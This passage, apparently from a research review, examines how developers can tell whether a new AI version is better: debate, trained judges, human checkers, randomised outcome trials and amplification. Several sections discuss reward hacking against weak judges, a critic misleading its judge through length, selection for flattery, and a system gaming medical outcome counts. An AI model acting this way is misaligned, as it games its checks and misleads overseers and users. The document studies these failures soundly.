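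*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on debate with 507 human judges. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read AI arguments, and chose again. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one statement, chosen without regard to whether it was true, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

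The gain from debate looks less impressive because the debate group's accuracy began below the 50 percent expected from random guessing and finished only modestly above it. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful when a system is training against a judge and learning its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, it gave higher and higher rewards while the share of correct answers fell. When the model in training also played a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without.

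This supports a modest version of the view, in which the judge stays the same and the help it receives improves with the system. But in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They could see that the critic was misleading the judge because they knew the right answers. A developer might not notice this in a debate about career advice, where the right answer is often unknown.

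### Training the judge

Developers can also train the judge itself. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early attempt, followed up *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by having the model also judge its own judgments. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, and again had it mark its own answers out of five, this time 11 times each. To train its judging, they took the answer whose marks varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that answer in pairs. They converted the results into Elo ratings and trained the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest.

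The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent over four rounds. The same procedure reached 35.5 percent without the stage in which the model judges its own judgments, so that stage accounts for about 4 points of the 16.5-point gain.

It is much less clear that the model became a better judge. GPT-4 picks the winners on AlpacaEval 2, and the researchers also used it as the main standard for the model's judging, so a model that had only learned GPT-4's preferences would do better on both. Even by that standard, the improvement was small, with agreement with GPT-4's rankings of 170 pairs of answers rising from 56.0 percent to 57.4 percent, a difference of two or three pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

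The model also developed a serious bias towards higher marks in its judging. When two judgments gave different marks, it preferred the one with the higher mark 63.0 percent of the time in the first round and 97.7 percent in the second. The average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Although the final win rate is good evidence that GPT-4 preferred the later answers, it is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise better ones.

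In *J-Zero*, Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the model produced it, rather than on the judge's own opinions. One kind of pair compares a combined answer with an answer written in one go. The other compares an answer from a copy of the model trained to answer tasks with one from a copy trained only to invent hard tasks. On three benchmarks of open-ended tasks, including creative writing, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds. With a fixed judge, the model improved at a similar rate for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 16.4.

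This is better evidence that a fixed judge can limit how much a system improves. But Chu and colleagues started with a model already trained to predict preferences, so the result doesn't show that a judge can be built from scratch. Language models also score the open-ended benchmarks, so the extra 4.4 points still depend on which answers other models rate highly.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the whole scoring system change during training. Every five training steps, an AI agent looked for faults in how the current system scored recent answers, such as high scores for unsupported statistics. It proposed changes, tried them on the same answers, and kept the current scoring if no change helped. Three models from different companies then scored the results on writing and roleplay.

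| Training method | Writing score | Roleplay score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed marking scheme | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed scheme for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Scoring revised during training | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final revised scoring, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The gain over fixed scoring is small for writing and much larger for roleplay. The most surprising result is in the last row, where using the final version of the judge from the start worked worse than revising it along the way. It should have worked at least as well if the revisions had simply produced a better judge, so much of the benefit seems to come from matching the scoring to the model's current faults. On this evidence, a developer would have to keep revising the judge rather than build a very good one in advance.

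### Whether help improves people's judgments

People tend to look for support for what they already believe, and reading an AI system's answer can lead them to believe it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people who check a model's work. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that it was right three times out of four.

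In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, but accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75 percent. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, although in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model was wrong.

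The second study gave people more time and better resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer first, and half also received its suggestions for what to look up. The group with suggestions got 73 percent right, and the group without got 74 percent. Ten other people who worked without AI help also averaged 73 percent, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

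The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to be useful. But the research also made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This continued after Recchia and colleagues began paying a $15 bonus for each correct answer. A developer could reduce the problem by having judges record a first opinion before seeing any help, and by hiding which answer the assistant prefers.

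All of these questions had right answers, so the researchers could tell when people were wrong. Peer review is closer to judging advice, because reviewers have to judge a paper's quality without an answer key. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in which an AI system gave reviewers optional feedback on their reviews. The feedback made reviews more specific and gave authors more to act on. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27 percent of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, which grew by 80 words. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people write fuller reviews, though these can still reach the wrong verdict.

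A much smaller study shows how hard it is to tell whether the verdicts improved. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated an ICLR submission after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them see the submission's true quality, or it may have drawn their attention to the same few points. One of the four, who also consulted the submission, worried that the critique was biased. We would expect greater agreement in either case, so a developer can't use agreement alone to show that assisted judges are better.

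### Shared blind spots

If the assistant comes from the same system as the answers, it may share that system's mistakes. Suppose the new adviser lacks the information that employers can usually enforce a repayment clause. Its critique probably won't mention the problem, and splitting the question into parts won't help if the same system answers them. The coach may then become more confident in bad advice because an assistant has checked it. Critics of the view conclude that a chain of such judges could approve one version after another without detecting an error they all share.

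Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested one form of this worry on short stories. Training often makes a model's writing more predictable. If the same training also made the model prefer predictable writing, then as a judge it would reward the decline in its own work. They took models from successive stages of training in two families of small open models, and had each one write stories and judge pairs of them. Measured by an unrelated model, stories from later stages were 7 to 9 percent more predictable in one family and 24 to 25 percent more predictable in the other.

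Training didn't increase any judge's preference for the more predictable of two stories by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out a rise of about five points for the most different pairs. It did make the judges more sensitive to length and to which story came first. The predictability result is reassuring, but each judge read only the other family's stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges favour their own family's writing or miss its particular mistakes.

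Supporters of the view reply that a developer can test the judge before relying on it. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their judges by pairing each story with a copy whose words were in random order. All the judges reliably chose the real story when asked which was better. But when asked which was "more creative", every trained judge failed, and one chose the scrambled copy 87 percent of the time. The test is crude, but it showed that the trained judges' answers about creativity meant very little, even though the question was reasonable.

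Leike proposes a more demanding test that uses subtle flaws, an idea he credits in the talk to a colleague. Researchers take a real question and answer, then make a second version of the answer with a flaw, such as omitting the repayment from a budget. They show each judge only one version, chosen at random, give some judges help, and check whether those judges find the flaw more often. In earlier work on summaries that Leike described, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques, although the effect was modest.

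A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Someone at the talk pointed out that an assistant might notice that a passage had been altered without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that this could distort the test, and also suggested that the model planting the flaws should be as strong as the assistant, so that the assistant can know about them. That makes sense for testing whether an assistant reports what it knows, but it doesn't address the worry about shared blind spots, because a model can't deliberately plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one.

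Employment lawyers could mark the errors in the system's real answers about contracts, and the developer could check whether judges with AI help find the same ones. This is a version of sandwiching, in which non-experts use AI help on questions that experts can already settle. Leike noted that it only works where there are experts we can trust. Lawyers can settle whether a repayment clause applies, but probably not whether a nurse should change careers.

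A fair test between the two sides would combine these methods over several versions of a system. Judges would look for both flaws planted by models from the system's own family and real errors found by outside experts. Some judges would work alone, some with help from the previous version, and some with help from an unrelated model about as capable as that version. The researchers would also include sound answers, because otherwise an assistant that flagged everything as flawed would get a perfect score.

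If the circularity objection is right, judges helped by the previous version should do well on planted flaws but poorly on the system's real errors, and judges helped by the unrelated model should find many more of those errors. For example, judges might catch 80 percent of the planted flaws but only 30 percent of the real errors with the previous version's help, and 60 percent of the real errors with the unrelated model's help. The objection would be much weaker if judges found about as many real errors with either assistant, and if assisted judges kept finding them in later versions as judges working alone began to miss them. Assisted judges would also have to do better than the assistant alone, which the participants in the confirmation-bias study did not.

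## The view that only results in the world count

Better-informed judges still give their opinion of advice before anyone has acted on it. The careers coach can say which answer seems right for the nurse, but on this view all that counts is what happens later, such as whether the nurse has a programming job a year on and whether her employer has billed her for the £4,000. Advice is good if the people who follow it do better than they would have done otherwise, and a text is good if it achieves its purpose for readers. A medicine leaflet is good if patients take the right dose, whatever a panel of editors thinks of the prose.

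Outcomes provide some of the independent check that the result of a finished game provides in Go. A judge may favour long or confident answers, but an answer's length and confidence don't affect the nurse's bank balance. Outcomes can also expose a mistake that an adviser and its judges share. If none of them knows that employers can usually enforce a repayment clause, the nurse will still get a bill, which reveals the mistake.

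One nurse's results can't show which version gives better advice, because nobody sees how she would have done with the other version. A developer has to randomly assign people to the old or new version and compare the two groups' average results.

### What happened after people took the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute experiment with 2,302 people who were broadly representative of UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their mood, sleep and anxiety, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people discussed a problem in the area they had chosen, and the model's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they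 included the person's own details. The ninth group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered the questions again straight afterwards, and about 95 percent did so once more two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. But the advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. On a well-being score that combined the questionnaires, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group right after the conversation. At the follow-up they were 0.02 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

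The hobby group also shows why a developer can't rely on asking users whether the advice helped. On a five-point scale, people who followed advice about a problem gave its effect on how they felt a rating about one point higher than people who didn't follow it. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about hobbies, so a developer without that control group could have mistaken it for evidence that the advice worked. The gap may exist because people who act on suggestions were already ready to change something.

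This trial tested only the version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, so it can't show whether GPT-4o gives better advice than its predecessor. It also can't show whether either conversation was better than none, since every participant had one. Two or three weeks is too short to judge a change of career.

One comparison within the trial resembles a test between versions. About half the people in the advice groups used a chatbot with access to their personal details, and the rest used the same model without them. Well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher among those whose chatbot had the details (interval 0.01 to 0.08). Outcomes can therefore distinguish two closely related advisers when roughly a thousand people use each. But even the personalised advice did no better than the hobby conversation, and Luettgau and colleagues think the details probably offset a drawback of dwelling on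 problems.

The result can depend on the choice of control group. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students an AI well-being app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation at week six, and less loneliness, but no significant change in depression or anxiety. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The students on the waiting list received nothing, so some of the gain may have come from having any new activity. A developer testing a new version should use its predecessor as the control.

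### Clinics, small businesses and pensions

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool in which GPT-4o checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

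The fall from 4.3 to 3.8 percent is a relative drop of 12 percent, about the same as the drop in treatment errors, so the patients may have gained as much as the records suggest. But reliably detecting a fall that small would take about 24,000 patients in each group, even if every visit were independent.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool at 16 of the clinics. The researchers gave it to 52 of 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. They phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided what counted as a failure.

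Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The expert panel clearly preferred the work of clinicians who had the tool, and in a review of 2,000 records, their odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher. The tool would have passed a gate based on expert opinion, but the results for patients' health were too uncertain to justify accepting or rejecting it.

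The experts may have rewarded better paperwork, as supporters of outcome measures could argue, or the trial may have been too small, as critics could argue, since Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate. The data fit both explanations. Large gains are easier to find on written cases with known answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a study of 68 students, those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. In the Kenyan trial, about 98 percent of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

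Good advice also has no effect if people ignore it. Agweyu and colleagues' panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of records from the same network, found that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent.

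Business advice can have opposite effects on different users. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide, then compared the two groups on an index of revenue and profit. The mentor's estimated average effect was an increase of 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the mentor, while those with stronger businesses may have done about 15 percent better.

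Otis and colleagues at first thought the weaker entrepreneurs had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to carry out, and found no sign that the questions or the advice itself explained it. A judge who read only the conversations would probably have missed this. Under Christiano's strict definition of "better", the mentor was neither better nor worse than the guide, because each suited some of the people likely to use it.

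In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two fixed recommendations and could revise their choice. One was a riskier portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30 percent in a single very high-risk fund, and the other was a more cautious portfolio from the newer GPT-4o. Each person's bonus depended on how their final portfolio did in a simulation.

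Choi and colleagues measured the influence of the advice by placing each portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the risky one was 1. People who saw the risky advice ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than people who saw the cautious advice. The advice changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk.

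Choi and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest between the two models, since each supplied only one portfolio. The result also depends on what counts as a good outcome. The risky advice had a higher expected return. The cautious advice had a higher Sharpe ratio if the products' returns were uncorrelated, but the risky advice had the higher ratio if the returns had a correlation of 0.2.

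People's opinions of a system also change as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of an intake survey, and a third's had no personal information. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it. Ratings of its competence and usefulness rose from day to day in all three groups, although the model stayed the same. A developer who compared this month's ratings with last month's could therefore mistake familiarity for improvement, and needs to run the old and new versions side by side instead.

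### The size and cost of a trial

For a trial between two versions, the size of the difference matters most. Let d be the difference between the average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of outcomes among individuals. By the same statistical standard as for paired comparisons, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per arm, and detecting 0.05 takes about 6,280. Gains of this size are plausible for one bootstrapping step. GPT-4's entire advantage over a printed guide in the Kenyan business trial was about 0.05 standard deviations, and it may have had no advantage.

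Measuring people before they get the advice reduces the noise. If the earlier score has a correlation of 0.7 with the later one, adjusting for it removes about half the variance, which halves the number of people needed. Otis and colleagues surveyed each business three times beforehand and four times afterwards, and their interval was about as narrow as one from a simple comparison of twice as many businesses.

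Partial compliance has the opposite effect. If the benefit is proportional to how much of the advice people adopt, and they adopt 37 percent of it, a difference of d = 0.1 shrinks to 0.037. The required sample size is proportional to 1/d², so the trial has to be about seven times as large.

| Difference if everyone follows the advice | People per arm | With a good earlier measurement | If 37% of the difference gets through |
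|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 45,900 |

The last column assumes no earlier measurement. The payments to participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study give a rough idea of the cost. At $20 an hour, with five sessions of about 26 minutes, an intake survey and a $4 bonus, each person who finished cost about $56. Two arms of 1,570 people would cost about $176,000, and two arms of 6,280 about $700,000. A large AI company could afford that occasionally, but doing it to approve every small step would be expensive.

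Finding enough time to measure results between releases is harder. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with at least three numbered versions in between, or about one every two months. Luettgau and colleagues finished their fieldwork within that interval, in a month, but GPT-4o was already more than a year old when they tested it, and GPT-5 had come out by the time they published. Recruitment and a six-week follow-up would barely fit into two months, and the results of pension advice can take decades to appear.

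A developer could need fewer participants by running trials less often. If four successive steps each add 0.05, the fourth version is 0.2 better than the starting point, and detecting that difference takes 390 people per arm, compared with 6,280 for a single step. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) measured progress across 13 language models by giving each of over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of the models to use on professional tasks. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8 percent. With six releases a year, that would be about 1.4 percent per release. A trend across 13 models is good evidence of progress over the whole period, but it doesn't identify which release made things worse, if one did.

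Companies with many users can also run trials on their own platforms. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments with millions of users and products at an online retailer. With a million people per arm, a developer could detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations. The remaining limit would be how well the company can observe the outcomes that matter. A shop records every sale, but a chatbot company usually doesn't find out whether the nurse got a job. The new version will also have advised half the people in the trial before the results are known, so such a trial works better as a staged release that can be reversed than as a test the version must pass before release.

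### Forecasting as a fast outcome test

A forecast can be checked without waiting for anyone to follow it. Two versions of the system can each give a probability that an event will happen next month, and the outcome shows which was closer. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

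If the true probability of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The best strategy is therefore to report an honest and accurate probability, and confident writing doesn't improve the score.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests of this kind between professional forecasters and AI bots. Both give probabilities for the same questions, and their scores depend on what happens.

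Comparing bots from one contest to the next doesn't isolate the effect of a single bootstrapping step, because developers can change the search tools and instructions as well as the models. A developer could isolate that effect by giving an old and a new model the same tools and questions on the same day.

The number of questions needed depends on whether the two versions tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one version's probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points and the other's by 10, on independent events that each have about a 50% chance of happening. Their expected scores then differ by 0.0125. If the two versions always err in the same direction, the effect of chance mostly cancels out and about 125 questions are enough to detect the difference, but if the directions are unrelated, it takes about 1,600. Either takes less work than following thousands of people for weeks.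 The developer has to wait for new events, though, because a newer model's training data may include the outcomes of old ones.

Forecasting is only part of what an adviser does. A version that predicts well how many career changers find programming jobs has information the nurse needs, but it might still explain the risks badly or forget to ask about her savings. Forecasts about her own case are harder to score, because if she keeps her hospital job, nobody learns whether the prediction about the programming course was right.

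### Texts that have a job to do

Readers' behaviour can show whether some kinds of writing achieve their purpose. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested a new version of a writing system directly against its predecessor. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text, and the older model was trained to imitate selected examples. To train the new model, AdLlama, the researchers compared pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text and counted the one with more clicks per view as the winner. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons so that it could score new text, then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well.

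They then randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers one of the two models for ten weeks in 2024. The advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions. Those with the new model, AdLlama, got 6.7 percent more clicks per view, with a p-value of 0.03. This is good evidence that AdLlama was better at getting clicks from people who didn't know they were judging the ads.

Even so, the test barely detected the gain. By a rough calculation from the p-value, a trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 9 percent. Detecting a 3 percent gain would take about 280,000 advertisers. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are rarer and so give a much noisier measure.

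For explanatory writing, a developer can test what readers have understood. *Translating Legalese* (2023) describes an experiment in which 120 people each read summaries of five US Supreme Court decisions and answered questions about them. For each decision, readers randomly received either a summary by legal professionals or one that GPT-4 had written for a seventh-grade reading level. The same design would work for comparing two versions of a system. With 600 readings, it could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, if each reading counts as one right or wrong answer and all are independent. Each reader needs minutes rather than weeks, so a larger test would be affordable.

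Fiction fits this view less well. A developer can record whether readers finish a story, recommend it or remember it a month later. But a reader might finish a thriller in one sitting and take a year over a novel they come to love. If the purpose of a story is to affect what readers think and feel, its result in the world is close to the opinion that measuring results was meant to replace.

### Outcomes that reward the wrong thing

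A system trained to improve an outcome can learn to raise the measure without helping anyone. For example, an advertisement can get clicks by promising something the page doesn't deliver. AdLlama's developers both trained and tested it on clicks, so their trial couldn't have revealed that problem. They did add a length penalty, because the model tended to write text that was too long.

Whether people follow advice is an especially poor measure of its quality. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it flattered them. A developer who promoted the version whose advice people followed most often could therefore select for flattery, even though the measure records actual behavior.

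Medical outcomes can also be manipulated, though less easily. Agweyu and colleagues' definition of treatment failure includes patients coming back with unresolved symptoms. A chatbot that talked to patients directly could lower that number by persuading them to stay at home. The researchers' phone calls would catch some of these cases, but a count from clinic records would not. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the tool first gave a red signal fell from 45 to 35 percent. They interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes, which fits the lower error rates, but clinicians could also have learned what to type to keep the signal from turning red.

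A developer can reduce the risk by testing a new version on outcomes it wasn't trained on. If the system was trained on clicks, the developer could measure purchases and refunds. If it was trained on users' satisfaction with career advice, the developer could measure their income and debts a year later. These measures take longer to collect than the ones they replace, and they are noisier, so the trials have to be larger.

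## The view that improvement can be inferred without a direct test

Few developers could run a randomised trial for every release. A developer might instead try to infer that a new version is better from how it was built or from its results on tasks a computer can score. AlphaZero's developers relied on the training procedure when they stopped requiring each new network to beat the previous best, although the network still learned from the result of every training game.

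### Falling back on the first answer

Suppose a system can spend an hour on an answer that normally takes it a second. It writes its usual answer, gets suggestions from ten copies of itself, writes a new draft, and submits whichever is better. Since it can fall back on its first answer if the new draft is worse, it seems that the amplified system can't do worse than the system alone. Christiano expressed a mild version of this hope about a scheme in which one copy gives another a hint before it answers. Even a copy that can't produce a very helpful hint can probably produce one that is better than nothing.

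The argument works only if the system can tell which draft is better. Let p be the share of new drafts that improve on the first answer, s the chance that the system switches when the new draft is better, and f the chance that it switches when the new draft is worse. If a good switch gains as much as a bad one loses, switching helps on average only when

p × s > (1 − p) × f

A system that judges correctly 70 percent of the time has an s of 0.7 and an f of 0.3. If half the new drafts are better, it switches to a better draft in 35 percent of cases and to a worse one in 15 percent, which is a clear gain. If only a fifth are better, it switches to a better draft in 14 percent of cases and to a worse one in 24 percent, so the extra hour makes its answers worse.

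A second draft written independently by the same system beats the first about half the time, so any ability to recognise quality will help. Drafts assembled from several copies' work can be much less reliable. In the first round of *J-Zero*, Claude preferred the small model's combined answers to that model's ordinary ones only 21 percent of the time. A consistent bias makes the problem worse, because a system that is biased towards long answers may switch to bad drafts more readily than to good ones. The more drafts it writes, the more likely it is to produce a long, bad one.

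A system that never switches from its first answer does no better or worse than that answer. The argument also leaves out distillation. The new, fast system answers at once, so it has no earlier answer to fall back on.

### A textbook that nobody understands

Christiano's 2016 account of amplification includes a task on which extra copies and extra time might not help. Many copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

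Choosing between two drafts of the textbook is hard for the same reason. One copy can check a line of algebra, and another can check that a symbol keeps its meaning from page to page. But someone probably has to understand curved space to judge which of two chapters would give a student the right idea of it. Similarly, if each copy reads only one chapter of a long novel, none of them may be able to tell whether the ending suits the beginning.

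Christiano calls a limit of this kind an obstruction. It divides the possible systems into a lower and an upper group, and amplification can't make any system in the lower group as good as any system in the upper one. A chain that meets an obstruction can keep producing new versions, each trained on the amplified answers of the last, and a developer who looks only at the procedure can't tell that the versions have stopped improving.

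### Yudkowsky's objection to the Go analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to treating AlphaGo as a model of amplification. He argued that AlphaGo's training stays directed at winning because winning is precisely defined.

He then imagined a Go program without that definition. It is a recurrent network, which can feed its internal state back into itself to spend longer on a move, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train another network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 rounds. They then start from that state and train the network to jump a further 200 rounds ahead. Yudkowsky expects the improvement to stall rather than continue indefinitely, even though the original network was choosing moves in order to win. By assumption, the network can't get arbitrarily better just by running for longer. The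 training also relies only on the answer the network eventually settles on, with no outside result to show whether the latest version plays better or worse.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believed that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky was prepared to trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos up to a point, but he doubted that he could trust one made up of people who work for only one day each. Christiano's plan needed that limit because nobody could collect enough training examples from people who each worked for a month. Yudkowsky asked how workers who could learn no more than algebra in their one day would invent an advanced method for training neural networks.

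Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far mental work can be split up, and he hoped to settle the disagreement with experiments on simpler tasks. The toy experiments he and his colleagues published later that year don't settle it, because a program split every problem correctly and supplied the basic facts.

Even if Christiano is right about where long thought leads, some steps on the way may not be improvements. The nurse might reach a good decision after a month of thinking and still have a worse plan in the second week than in the first. A developer deciding whether to replace this month's version needs to know whether that particular step is an improvement.

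In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) explains that amplification would have to correct errors as AlphaGo Zero's search does. If the network mistakenly rates a bad position as good, the search will steer towards it. But the search also examines the positions that follow, finds that they are worse than the network predicted, and corrects the rating. AlexMennen hopes that human oversight during amplification will correct errors from distillation in a similar way.

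More thinking time won't correct a writing system that scores ornate metaphors too highly. The system will probably add more metaphors until the person overseeing it objects, so the scheme still depends on that person's judgment of prose.

### A guarantee of confidence

A recent theorem appears to offer a guarantee with no outside judge at all. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which a model rewards its own answers. Yuan and colleagues' model did this by giving marks out of five. In the theorem, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer:

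r(y | x) = ln π(y | x)

An answer therefore earns a high reward if the model was already likely to give it. Call the model's most probable answer to a prompt its favourite. The theorem limits the share of prompts on which, after T rounds with n training examples each, the model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that share is at most of the order of

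1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the next most likely. The quantity κ₀ measures the starting model's lack of confidence, and is the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely response. The whole expression shrinks with more examples, and the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with more rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude from this exponential decrease that self-rewarding training can overcome a poor start.

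Every quantity describing the model here comes from its own probabilities, and none depends on whether an answer is good. If a system tells the nurse to retrain 40 percent of the time and to stay put 35 percent of the time, the training could raise the first figure to 99 percent whichever advice is better. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the reward in those rounds is still the model's own probability.

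Making a model more confident can also make it more accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on each of 80 mathematics problems, and 30 percent of the time on each of 20 harder ones, where it gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. It gets 54 percent right overall. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets 80 percent right, though it now gets all 20 of the harder problems wrong. This works because the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often correct. The same training may not improve stories, because the most probable story is more likely to be conventional than good.

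The theorem also supports a weaker conclusion about repeated rounds than it seems to, because extra rounds can reduce the limit by half at most. Since c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term in the brackets can't be larger than the first.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A developer who doesn't trust the procedure can still measure something that a computer can score, and assume that writing and advice improve along with it. One candidate is how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives "chocolate" 20 percent, the score for that token is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. A model that gives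 it 30 percent scores 1.20, and lower is better. The average over N tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

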